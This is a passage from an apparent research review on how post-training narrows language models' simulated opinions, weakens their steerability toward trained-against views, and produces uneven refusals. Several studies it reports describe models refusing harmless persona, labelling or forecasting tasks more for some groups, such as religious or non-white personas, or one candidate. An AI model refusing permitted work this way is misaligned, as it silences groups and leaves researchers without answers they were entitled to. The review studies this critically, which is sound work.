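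Less diversity is sometimes an improvement on tasks with right answers. Karouzos and colleagues found that part of the loss on these tasks came from models making fewer mistakes, which accounted for more than 90% of it on one programming test. This explanation doesn't apply to opinions, which have no wrong answers to remove. In the version with two teachers, diversity fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested topics, compared with 62% across all tasks at the imitation stage. The measure can't show which viewpoints disappeared or whether the remaining ones match those of any human population.

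### Results by question

Ziaei's six questions show where a loss of spread matters. The table gives the spread ratios of two post-trained models, the survey-trained Tulu 3 and GPT-4o.

| Question | Survey-trained Tulu 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| How important family is | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Whether men make better political leaders | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Confidence in religious institutions | 0.97 | 1.09 |
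| Confidence in the government | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Both models lost nearly all the variety in their answers about family, but this did little harm because almost everyone says family is very important. The models were correct about 88% to 90% of the time.

The most common answer worldwide to the question about wife-beating is that it is never justifiable. Tulu 3 gave this answer for all 1,544 simulated people, and it was right for 79% of them. But on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10, the average answer in Kenya was 3.44, with a standard deviation of 2.95. Tulu 3 never refused the question, but its uniform answers left out a real disagreement among Kenyans.

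Both models kept far more variety on religion than on confidence in the government, and GPT-4o also kept more on homosexuality, so a topic's sensitivity doesn't explain how much variety the models kept. The personas offer a better explanation, because a model that always gives the likeliest answer will vary it only when the persona changes which answer is likeliest. The personas state each person's religion, which helps to predict confidence in churches and mosques, and their summary of the person's values draws partly on that person's survey answers about homosexuality and women leaders. They include nothing as informative about the government or domestic violence.

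GPT-4o could describe disagreement that its own answers did not show. When Ziaei asked it for the probability of each answer and then drew one at random using those probabilities, the spread ratio on wife-beating rose from 0.00 to 1.02. But on the importance of family, the ratio rose to 2.02, twice the real spread. Overall accuracy also fell by 12 percentage points.

These breakdowns cover only post-trained models, so they don't show how much of each loss post-training caused. The collapse on the wife-beating question wasn't inevitable, since Qwen 3.5 9B went through the same kind of survey training and kept a spread ratio of 1.02. However, it was right less often than Tulu 3 (63% against 79%).

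### Changes in the answers themselves

Post-training may also change which answer a model gives the highest probability. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a collection of 25.9 million responses by 208,021 people in behavioural experiments. They measured how much probability the base and post-trained versions of models gave to each person's actual response. The base version predicted the responses better in almost every comparison, across three model families.

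Binz and colleagues found that models picked people's actual responses less often after post-training. Loss of randomness can't be the whole explanation, because making the models more certain would not by itself have changed their favourite answers or made them pick people's responses less often. The differences were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But they grew from 0.02 in the Qwen2 generation to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models improved.

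Most of these experiments concern choices, language and reasoning rather than political or religious opinion, and the largest losses were in reasoning and language. Training a model to reason correctly plausibly makes it worse at predicting people's mistakes. But further training can also improve prediction. Centaur, trained on records of earlier experiments, predicted people better than its base model did, even on new tasks. Whether further training harms prediction depends on what it rewards, and assistants aren't trained to reproduce the range of answers a group of people would give.

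*Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) examines what people and models say about social groups, and compares six base models with their post-trained versions. In the first of two studies, each prompt gave a person's identity and stated whether the person liked, disliked or felt neutral about a group, such as gay people or Republicans. The model then had to complete the person's opinion of that group, and GPT-4o classified the replies.

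The base models refused about 2% of the time, and the post-trained models up to ten times as often. Given the same prompt, the post-trained models moralised in about 40% of replies, compared with 1% for the base models. A third of the prompts called for a negative view. About a third of the base models' replies expressed one, but only 9% of the post-trained models' replies did, even when those models were told not to editorialise.

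The sensitivity of the subject did not by itself explain how much post-training changed the models' answers. Post-trained models were almost as willing as base models to give an opinion of Republicans or Democrats, and as consistent with the attitude in the prompt. One of the largest gaps between base and post-trained models was on people with a different favourite colour, about whom the post-trained models often gave no opinion.

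In the second study, both the base and the post-trained models refused less than 0.1% of the time. Lyman and colleagues gave the models personas based on 1,322 Americans from an earlier study, and asked for four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. They left out one pair of models that mostly supplied a single word. The base models' descriptions were more negative than those of the real respondents, and the post-trained models' descriptions were more positive. Post-training also made the descriptions less extreme, which took them further from the human ones.

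People and base models both described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and post-training greatly reduced this difference. This makes the models' portrayal of public opinion less accurate, though a developer might welcome it as a reduction in bias. Post-trained models were better at supplying four words and stopping, and it was usually easier to tell which party the simulated speaker supported, as it was with real people.

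A count of refusals would miss most of these changes. Every version of Tulu 3 gave a usable answer to all 10,000 of Ziaei's prompts, yet the first stage of post-training removed half the spread. Together with SimBench's results, this suggests that the same training can make a model slightly less faithful to human views where people agree and much less faithful where they are divided, even if the model never refuses to answer. Models would then represent contested subjects less faithfully even if developers had never singled those subjects out. The loss should be as large for an evenly divided question about dental charges as for an equally divided one about abortion, unless the training also rewards one side of the abortion debate.

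## Training experiments: what happens to the view a model is trained against

Training a model to favor one side of a disagreement may stop it from giving the other side's answers by default, and may also make it lose the ability to give them when told to. Only the loss of ability would directly damage its portrayals of people. Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of one-sided training from those of everything else developers do, so several research teams have trained models toward one side themselves and then asked them to give the other side's answers.

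### Training toward one side of everyday values

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote the questions and research students checked them. Each question offers two reasonable actions on opposite sides of one of six cultural values, which come from the psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework for comparing national cultures. In one question, the choice is between defending your view against a team leader's and deferring to the leader's experience. In others, it is between individual choice and loyalty to a group, or between a fixed travel plan and a flexible one.

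The researchers trained twelve copies each of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, one for each side of each of six values. Each copy was trained toward its side on only about 220 to 250 questions. For testing, the researchers held out every question about work and family and a third of the questions on other subjects.

In the default test, the model answered the question from a prompt that mentioned neither side. In the steering test, the prompt described one side as a principle to follow without exception, even against the model's own preference. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the right action for both sides, so random guessing would succeed on 25% of questions.

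Before training, Llama 3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions. After it was trained to imitate one side's answers, it was steerable on only 0.9% of the test questions. It chose the trained side by default on virtually all of them, and almost always did so even when the prompt requested the other side. The results were nearly the same for work and family, so the models had learned to favour a value rather than just particular answers.

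The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When Llama was told to argue for the side it had been trained against, its average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Its answers therefore still leaned toward the requested side, although it could hardly ever pick that side's answer when given two options.

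A model can have a one-sided default and still be easy to steer, so its own opinions are a poor guide to how well it can express someone else's. The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The default shifted almost completely at every training strength they tried, but steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest setting and fell below 25% at the strongest.

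### Cannot recognise or will not give

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer the other side would give, or because it can tell but gives its usual answer anyway. To separate these cases, Dierking and colleagues gave the models the same questions and principles but asked only which action matched the principle, telling them that the question was not about their own preference. They counted a failure on the steering test as "won't" if the model passed this recognition test, and as "can't" if it failed both.

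The share of questions on which Llama recognised both sides' answers fell from 76% to 11% during training, and most steering failures were of the "can't" kind. Dierking and colleagues call the "won't" failures refusals and describe their share as small. These failures occurred on about 10% of questions in the final Llama models, which recognised both sides' answers on 11% but could be steered on 0.9%. The model chose the trained side's action rather than explicitly declining to answer the multiple-choice question, so a count of explicit refusals would miss both kinds of failure.

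They then trained the finished Llama models on the recognition task, using the original training questions and the correct answers for both sides. On the test questions, recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default 90% of the time. Developers could therefore keep a preferred default and restore much of a model's ability to express the alternative. The default weakened in some copies, falling to 35% in one.

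The models probably still knew the opposing view. Random guessing would pass the recognition test on 25% of questions, so a score of 11% suggests that the models often chose the trained side's action whichever principle they saw. They could still argue for the other side in prose, and they recovered after a few training steps. They may therefore have only stopped using the instruction in multiple-choice questions. The recovery doesn't settle whether they had kept the knowledge, because the recognition and steering prompts are worded so similarly that practice on one might carry over to the other.

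### When the training labels disagree

Real preference data contain disagreement, so Dierking and colleagues also trained on mixed labels. They trained reward models, which score possible answers, on preferences that favoured one side in 100%, 75% or 55% of questions. They then trained Llama to produce answers that scored highly, while limiting how far it changed from the original model.

A 25% minority in the training labels made almost no difference. At the strongest setting, Llama chose the majority's side by default on 93% of questions after training on a 75/25 split, compared with 92% after unanimous labels and 70% after a 55/45 split. Reward models trained on the 75/25 labels learned which side usually won but not how often, which explains much of this pattern. They gave the majority's answer a higher score on at least 83% of new questions for every value, and usually on well over 90%.

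*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found similar amplification with real survey questions. The researchers selected OpinionQA questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They trained three base models on mixtures with 0% to 100% of one group's answers. On reworded versions of the training questions, the models' answers were more one-sided than the mixture. The preference also carried over to new questions, but less strongly. Having the models reason before answering reduced the amplification, while adding general task data did not eliminate it.

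Liu and colleagues also told models to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. The table shows how often one Llama model switched, depending on its preference after the first stage of training and after the second, final stage.

| Preference after the first stage | Final preference | Answers switched when told to |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 58% |
| Democratic | Democratic | 14% |
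| Republican | Republican | 2% |
| Democratic | Neutral | 5% |
| Republican | Neutral | 7% |

The last two rows show that a model can give balanced answers by default and still be very hard to steer. Later training cancelled the average preference but did not make the model more responsive to instructions. But these were base models that had learned little beyond answering survey questions, so an assistant with extensive practice following instructions would probably switch more often.

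### Politics and religion

Dierking and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3.1 on questions from Pew surveys. They chose 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans had opposing majorities of more than 65%, and 97 questions that divided atheists from Protestants in the same way. About half the questions in each set were for testing, which left only 50 on religion.

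The table compares these results with those for everyday values. The default figures are averages across the copies trained toward each side, so they start at 50%.

| Questions | Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday values | Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| | Steerable to both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
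| | Both sides recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics | Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| | Steerable to both sides | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| | Both sides recognised | 13% | 33% | 64% |
| Religion | Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 89% | 89% |
| | Steerable to both sides | 42% | 32% | 78% |
| | Both sides recognised | 14% | 19% | 78% |

One-sided training again reduced the models' steerability, but by much less. Llama was already hard to steer on politics and gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the questions by default. A shortage of text about American politics probably doesn't explain this, since recognition training on a few hundred questions raised steerability well above its original level.

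The political results are evidence against the idea that models become harder to steer because they can't recognise the other side's answer. Recognition rose from 13% to 33% during the one-sided training, while steerability fell from 46% to 31%. Even before training, Llama followed both instructions on far more questions than it passed on the recognition test, so a model doesn't need to pass that test to be steered.

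Neither score also measures disagreement within a group. The correct answer is always the group's majority position, so a model that portrayed every very conservative Republican as holding that position would get a perfect score. Restoring steerability might therefore let a model give a neglected group's typical opinion without reducing flattening.

### Setting the mix of views in advance

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent a one-sided default from forming. In stance-distribution matching, a developer chooses how often each view should appear, and training penalises the model for departing from that mix. It adds a third term to the usual balance between reward and staying close to the starting model:

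average reward − (1/β) × KL(p, p₀) − (1/η) × KL(s, q)

where s is the share of the model's answers that express each view, q is the developer's target, and a smaller η enforces the target more strictly. The researchers prove that the best solution changes only how often each view appears. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different answers stay as ordinary reward training would leave them.

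In the earlier example of ordinary reward training, a reward gap of 0.1 turned a 50/50 split into 99.3/0.7 when β was 50. With the new term, a 50/50 target and η at 1, the same gap gives a split of about 52/48, and increasing β further would barely change it.

One judge model identifies questions that involve the chosen value, and another rates the stance of the model's answers from 1 to 7. Training then rewards stances that have appeared too rarely. Dierking and colleagues tested this on two versions of a Llama 3 model. In the first, they rewarded answers that favoured competition and success while setting a target for attitudes to hierarchy. The rewarded side's share of default answers rose from 43% to 97%, while the divergence from the hierarchy target fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the rewarded side's share rose from 82% to 91%, and the divergence from a target for individualism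 fell from 1.12 to 0.67.

The method controls the mix of views across all relevant questions, not the response distribution for each one. A model could meet a 50/50 target by always favouring hierarchy at school and always opposing it at work. To represent public opinion, it would need a separate survey-based target for each question. Dierking and colleagues did not test whether the method preserves steerability.

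*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) uses a different form of post-training that targets steerability more directly. On new tasks, its models were usually about as steerable as the corresponding base models. In 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, they assigned probabilities to the correct answers slightly or substantially better than the base models did.

### Opinions that move on untrained subjects

Training can change a model's position on a disagreement that the training data never mentions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either left-leaning or right-leaning answers. The answers were written in dry academic prose, were factually defensible, and passed a moderation filter. The right-leaning answer about the best tax base, for example, stressed the economic costs of taxing capital, while the left-leaning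 one stressed the concentration of wealth.

The models' answers then became partisan on subjects such as criminal justice, health and cultural taste. On 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, the model trained on left-leaning economics chose the left option 84% of the time, compared with 23% for the model trained on right-leaning economics. Training on 100 questions about musical taste also shifted political answers. So did training on 50 examples of workplace advice focused on diversity and inclusion, which a company might use to build a human-resources assistant.

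Graham and colleagues also measured how much closer each model's answers on OpinionQA were to Democrats' than to Republicans'. The difference was 0.05 for the original GPT-4.1, 0.07 after training on left-leaning economics, and 0.01 after training on right-leaning economics. The table gives the difference by topic. A negative number means the model was closer to Republicans. The table includes the four topics that Graham and colleagues single out for large changes and two that barely changed.

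| Survey topic | Left-leaning economics | Right-leaning economics | Left-leaning music | Right-leaning music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns (2020 survey) | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.23 | −0.23 |
| Economic inequality | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Family and relationships | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.11 | −0.14 |
| Sexual harassment | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Race in America | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Trust in science | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

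The models' answers about race hardly moved, though race is at least as sensitive a subject as family life, so sensitivity alone doesn't explain the pattern. The measure may explain part of it, because a model's distances from the two parties cannot differ by more than the distance between the parties. This leaves the most room for movement on topics where Democrats and Republicans disagree most.

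Other experiments found that training on one subject can change a model's opinions on others. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a model to support either coastal or southern American teams changed some of its political answers, for no clear reason. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) compared models trained on mostly Democratic feedback with models trained on mostly Republican feedback. On political subjects outside the training, one family of models kept at least about two thirds of the original partisan gap, while other families kept less.

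This spread across topics can also improve fidelity. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026), training a model on Pew questions about one topic brought its answers closer to people's on nearly every other topic. Whether the spread does harm depends on what the training teaches. None of the studies that shifted models' opinions by training them on economics, music or sports tested how well the models then portrayed people on the other side, so their results concern the models' default opinions.

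### From experiments to deployed assistants

Dierking and colleagues say that their experiments don't describe deployed models, whose training combines many aims. GPT-4.1 mini supports this caution, because it had already been through OpenAI's post-training when the experiment began and was still highly steerable in both directions on everyday values. Ordinary post-training evidently doesn't have to cause the near-total loss that one-sided training produced. The same may not hold for more partisan subjects, since Llama was only weakly steerable on politics at the start, though the cause is unclear.

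Mixing in other data weakens at least some of these effects. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of neutral assistant data to their economics examples, the average leftward shift fell by half, and the rightward shift almost disappeared. Commercial post-training includes far more unrelated material, but it also lasts longer and may favour one side in many small ways at once.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test by training Llama and Qwen models on widely used datasets. They recorded whether the models supported, opposed or stayed neutral on 550 questions about subjects such as abortion and immigration. Imitating example answers set the models' stances early in training. Later training on human preferences usually changed the share of each stance by 20 percentage points or less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed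 in style rather than opinion. When they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, one preference method changed the models' stances strongly, while another still had almost no effect. The one-sided rewards in Dierking and colleagues' experiments are therefore probably much stronger than those in ordinary preference data.

The example answers may matter more. Bhatia and colleagues sampled relevant answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an OpenAI assistant, and found that 72% were neutral. Training one Llama model on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. If assistants learn from similar examples, their training may often work against firm opinions in general, rather than against the left's or the right's. That could make committed people on both sides harder to portray, but Bhatia and colleagues measured only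 the models' own stances.

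## Refusal audits: whose answers go missing

A model can also leave out some people's views by refusing to answer as them. Pollsters have a similar problem, called non-response, when some of the people they contact won't take part. The missing answers do little harm if these people resemble the respondents, but otherwise the results shift toward the respondents' views.

Suppose a researcher gives a model 1,000 personas, half of them very religious, and the model refuses to answer as 42.6% of the very religious ones and 7.8% of the others. It answers for 287 very religious personas and 461 others, so the very religious make up 38% of the answers instead of 50%. If 70% of the very religious and 30% of the others support some policy, true support is 50%, but the simulated poll shows 45%, even though the answers for each group match that group's views.

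The size of the error depends on how many personas the model refuses and how different they are:

TV(all, answered) = r × TV(refused, answered)

where r is the share of personas the model refuses, "answered" is the response distribution for the personas it answers for, "refused" is the distribution it would have produced for the rest, and "all" combines the two. In the example, r is 0.25 and the refused personas differ from the others by 0.18, which gives a distance of 0.05. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so refusals can't shift a response distribution by more than the refusal rate.

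Researchers can correct for refusals more easily than pollsters can for non-response, because they know the traits of every missing persona. In the example, counting each remaining very religious persona 1.74 times and each of the others 1.08 times would restore the true total. The correction assumes that the refused personas would have answered like others with the same traits. It doesn't work when the model refuses every persona in a group.

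### One model's refusals about abortion

The refusal rates in the example come from *Behavioral Coherence* (Sharma, Mampally and colleagues, 2025), which gave language models a 20-item questionnaire about the stigma of having an abortion. The questions cover topics such as guilt, fear of gossip and support from close friends. The researchers wrote 627 personas of American women who had had abortions, matching the mix of ages, races, education levels and religious traits in the study that developed the questionnaire. They ran every persona three times on each of six models, and kept five for the main analysis after one failed a consistency check. Only Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model from 2024, ever refused outright.

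Llama refused in 171 of its 1,881 runs, or 9%. It refused 107 personas at least once, but only 17 of them all three times. The table shows how often it refused each group at least once.

| Trait | Share of personas that Llama refused at least once |
|---|---|
| Age | 15–18: 60%; 19–24: 7%; 25–29: 15%; 30–39: 15%; 40 and over: 34% |
| Race or ethnicity | White: 8%; Hispanic: 13%; Black: 18%; Asian or Pacific Islander: 25%; other: 75% |
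| Education | Less than high school: 61%; high school: 35%; some college: 4%; degree: 17% |
| Religiosity | Not at all: 24%; somewhat: 8%; very: 43% |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model's safety filters most often blocked personas with several markers of social vulnerability, such as being young, less educated, very religious or non-white. This fits the highest refusal rates well, but not all of the table. Llama also refused women over 40 more than twice as often as women aged 25 to 39, graduates four times as often as women with some college, and women with no religious feeling three times as often as the somewhat religious. For all four traits, the largest group had the lowest refusal rate, and it is unclear why.

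The groups also overlap. The researchers gave at least 28 of the 35 teenage personas a high-school education or less, so the high rates for young and less educated personas partly reflect the same refusals. Some of Llama's messages cited the involvement of a minor. Others stated that the model could not "promote or condone" abortion, or that the questionnaire's answer options were stigmatising.

The worked example overstates how much these refusals affected the results. The 7.8% rate applies only to somewhat religious personas, and both rates count a persona as refused if the model refused even once in three runs. Sharma and colleagues averaged the valid answers, so they lost only the 17 personas (2.7%) that Llama refused in all three runs. Asking again recovered answers for most of the female personas that had been refused. A complete set of answers would not have guaranteed an accurate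 picture of human views, since the models that never refused also departed from the human answers.

### Which groups draw refusals

Naming almost any social group can make some models refuse a harmless request. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models to label texts as a person from one of 15 groups would. The models had to judge how offensive a text was, how polite it was, or whether one sentence followed logically from another. On average, they refused 14.7% of the time on offensiveness, 5.6% on politeness and 1.4% on logic.

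Across the tasks, the models refused most often for Black personas (14.7%) and White personas (12.3%), followed by transgender women, transgender men and Muslims (all about 8%). They refused least often for able-bodied people, men, atheists and women (all between 4% and 5%), followed by Christians (5.6%). The high rate for White personas suggests that mentioning any race made refusals more likely.

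The choice of model affected refusal rates most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording of the prompt. Two Llama 2 models refused 77% and 87% of the time on the offensiveness task and accounted for 70% of all refusals on it. Rates in the Llama family then fell to 23% for Llama 3 8B, 6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. The rate for Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 17% in version 1.5 to zero in version 2.5. In Google's Gemma family, the rate rose from 0.2% for the first 7-billion-parameter model to 13% for Gemma 2 9B.

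Refusals also vary with the group a request targets. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 requests for harmful text, such as an essay arguing that some group shouldn't hold important jobs. They changed only the group named, using 41 groups, and sent the requests to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused most often to attack Jews, Muslims, Mexicans and transgender people. They were more willing to attack men, Americans, Christians, atheists and heterosexuals, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

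Models should refuse these requests, so the problem is that they protect some groups less than others. Muslims and transgender people ranked high in both studies, while men, Christians and atheists ranked low. Safety training may have taught models to treat certain group names as warning signs, whether the prompt attacks the group or asks for its members' views. If so, refusals meant to protect a group could also make its members' views harder to survey. Neither study tested this on opinion questions.

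Nationality can also have a large effect on refusals. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models how they would feel about, for example, renting a room to an American or a North Korean with a mental health condition. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the prompts asked what should be done, such as whether to grant housing assistance, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models, Gemma 3 and Mistral, never refused. The North Korean prompts may have triggered caution about sanctions rather than prejudice.

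Refusals can also affect models' estimates of public opinion. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used answers that several models gave almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The prompt asked what percentage of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, declined to make this prediction for Kamala Harris but made it for Donald Trump.

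Parikh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3 Haiku gave no usable prediction for Harris because of deliberate safeguards against misleading election forecasts, but these would not explain why it treated the two candidates differently. They warn that excluding models that refuse leaves a sample of the more confident ones. All nine models that gave usable predictions for Harris overestimated the share of voters who viewed her favourably, typically by 10 to 15 percentage points. A prediction from Claude 3 Haiku might have been more accurate, but the other nine would still have been too high.

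### Refusals that never reach the results

Like OpinionQA, many simulated surveys leave refusals out of their scores. *Necessary for What?* (2026), which uses OpinionQA's Pew data, calculates each response distribution only from the likelihoods of the valid answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) also drops "don't know" and "refused" before scoring. One of its models is Llama-3.1-8B, whose refusals were very uneven in the abortion study. Leaving refusals out helps if the researcher wants the model's best guess, but it hides the refusals an ordinary user would see.

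Keeping refusals in the data doesn't necessarily make the problem visible. Kashif and colleagues tried seven automatic measures of bias, including word lists, a toxicity classifier and language models acting as judges. The two judges that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones usually rated a polite refusal as unbiased. With refusals excluded, Mistral flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans, but with refusals included, the ratio fell to 3.78. Including refusals therefore made the group that the model refused most appear to suffer less bias. Only one measure moved the other way, because its list of hurtful words included "can" and its software split "can't" into "can" and "t", so it counted the "can't" in refusals as hurtful.

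Punctuation also affected the count of refusals. Twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans spelled "can't" with a curly apostrophe, but the original search looked only for a straight one. Missing them would have lowered the ratio of North Korean to American refusals on questions about action from 1.76 to 1.15. Kashif and colleagues recommend publishing each group's refusal rate alongside the scores for the answers.

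### How often models refuse opinion questions now

Language models once refused to answer often enough to ruin a simulated survey. Wang and colleagues compared written answers with first-token probabilities and found that Llama-2-7B refused 51.4% of the time on 414 OpinionQA questions. The largest Llama 2 model refused less than 10% of the time, and stricter instructions about the answer format generally reduced refusals. These rates were far above the 1% to 2% that Santurkar and colleagues had reported for some earlier models, partly because Wang and colleagues counted refusals in the written text.

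The closest recent counterpart, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), uses the European Social Survey. The researchers asked ten commercial models 53 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, without assigning them personas. Eight of the questions got no usable answer from at least one model, and the last column leaves these out.

| Model | Refusals, all 53 questions | Refusals, the 45 that every model answered |
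|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, medium reasoning | 9.5% | 8.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The refusal rate fell from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 but more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. For most models, refusals were concentrated on the eight excluded questions, most of which concerned controversial topics or particular institutions. The two rates for Opus 4.7 imply that it refused these eight about 70% of the time. Four of the eight are also among the questions that people most often leave unanswered.

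A model that often declines to give its own opinion may still help other people express theirs. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested whether models treat political sides evenly. Opus 4.7 refused only 3% of requests and GPT-5.5 refused 1%. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 7%, although DeepSeek V4 had hardly ever refused the European questions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models writing tasks on issues in the 2026 Swedish election and classified 0.9% of 146,350 outputs as refusals. DeepSeek again had the highest rate, at 2.9%.

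A model's refusal rate on one test poorly predicts its rate on another, because refusals depend on the questionnaire as much as the subject. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), five of eight models gave usable answers more than 97% of the time, while Claude refused 18.4% of the time. Models were most likely to refuse a questionnaire that asked them to weigh one outcome against another. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate varies even more widely. It refused almost none of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' logic questions, 9% of the abortion questionnaires, and 76% of Kashif and colleagues' questions about what should be done.

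The definition of refusal also changes the rate. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press 13 models for their opinions on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. They counted a model as neutral, not refusing, if it discussed both sides without choosing one. By this standard, only Llama 4 Maverick refused any topics regardless of which side the user took, and it refused three. Looking at individual conversations, Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 7.9%. When the user argued a case instead of asking for an opinion, no model refused more than about 1% of the time.

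In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) counted an answer without a position as a refusal and found far more refusals. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk before asking six assistants a question. On abortion, GPT gave every kind of user an answer, Gemma never took a position, and Claude took one with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. All six assistants took sides on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, so they were able to state a preference.

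These results concern models' default opinions. In a simulated survey, an answer that avoids taking a position would usually appear as a middle option. Refusal counts would not include it, because it would be a wrong answer instead of a missing one.

Personas seem to reduce refusals on opinion questions, although they increased them in Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' labelling tasks. A persona lets the model attribute an opinion to somebody else, but a labelling task doesn't ask for a personal opinion, so adding a group's name can only make it more sensitive. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models answer an 18-item questionnaire about the world under four assigned identities. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused a fifth of the European questions when speaking for itself, answered every item under three of the identities. It refused to answer as the fourth, a tax evader,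 even on a mild question such as whether the world is a safe place. No other model declined any of the four identities.

### How much of the error refusals can explain

Refusals could in principle have shifted a response distribution for Llama-2-7B by as much as 0.51, more than enough to make an otherwise accurate distribution useless. Current models appear to refuse much less often when answering as other people. Tulu 3, for example, answered all of Ziaei's persona prompts. If a model refuses 3% of personas, refusals can add at most 0.03 to the total variation distance. By comparison, GPT-5.2's average distance in Morris and Leff's survey was about 0.43.

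Newer models still make errors far too large for occasional refusals to explain. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas played by GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, chose between two options on eight issues. The share choosing each option differed from the real population's by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini. To cause an average error that large, refusals alone would have to cover at least 31% of the personas. In an American version, GPT-6-sol flattened disagreement on three of five questions, with 97% to 100% of its personas giving the same answer.

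Refusals therefore explain little of the unevenness in most recent studies of simulated opinion, but a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one group. If a group makes up 2% of the personas and a model always refuses to answer as its members, the group disappears from the results even though the overall refusal rate is 2%. The limit on the error therefore applies to each group separately. For very religious women in the abortion study, that limit would have been as high as 0.43 if the researchers had discarded every persona that Llama refused even once.

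Refusals can also remove whole questions from a comparison. Wightman and colleagues compared models only on the 45 questions that all ten had answered, which was the fair way to rank them. But this removed some of the most contentious subjects, so the scores can't show how well the models match people on them. The problem is probably greatest for researchers who choose small open models because they are cheap and easy to inspect. Llama-3.1-8B, which produced the most uneven refusals in these studies, is a common choice for simulated surveys.

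## Tests on sensitive topics and disapproved views

Most current models answer nearly every survey question when asked to answer as someone else, so inaccurate answers are a larger risk than missing ones. Accuracy could suffer on contentious subjects because the topic is sensitive or because the view is disapproved. A topic is sensitive if people find it painful, embarrassing or risky to discuss. A view is disapproved if a model's post-training discourages the model from expressing it. A topic can be sensitive even if an assistant would readily express every common view about it.

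| | Post-training permits every common view | Post-training discourages a common view |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic | Whether to tell relatives about an abortion | Whether a man may beat his wife |
| Ordinary topic | Which books to read | Whether to hide one's real reasons from other people |

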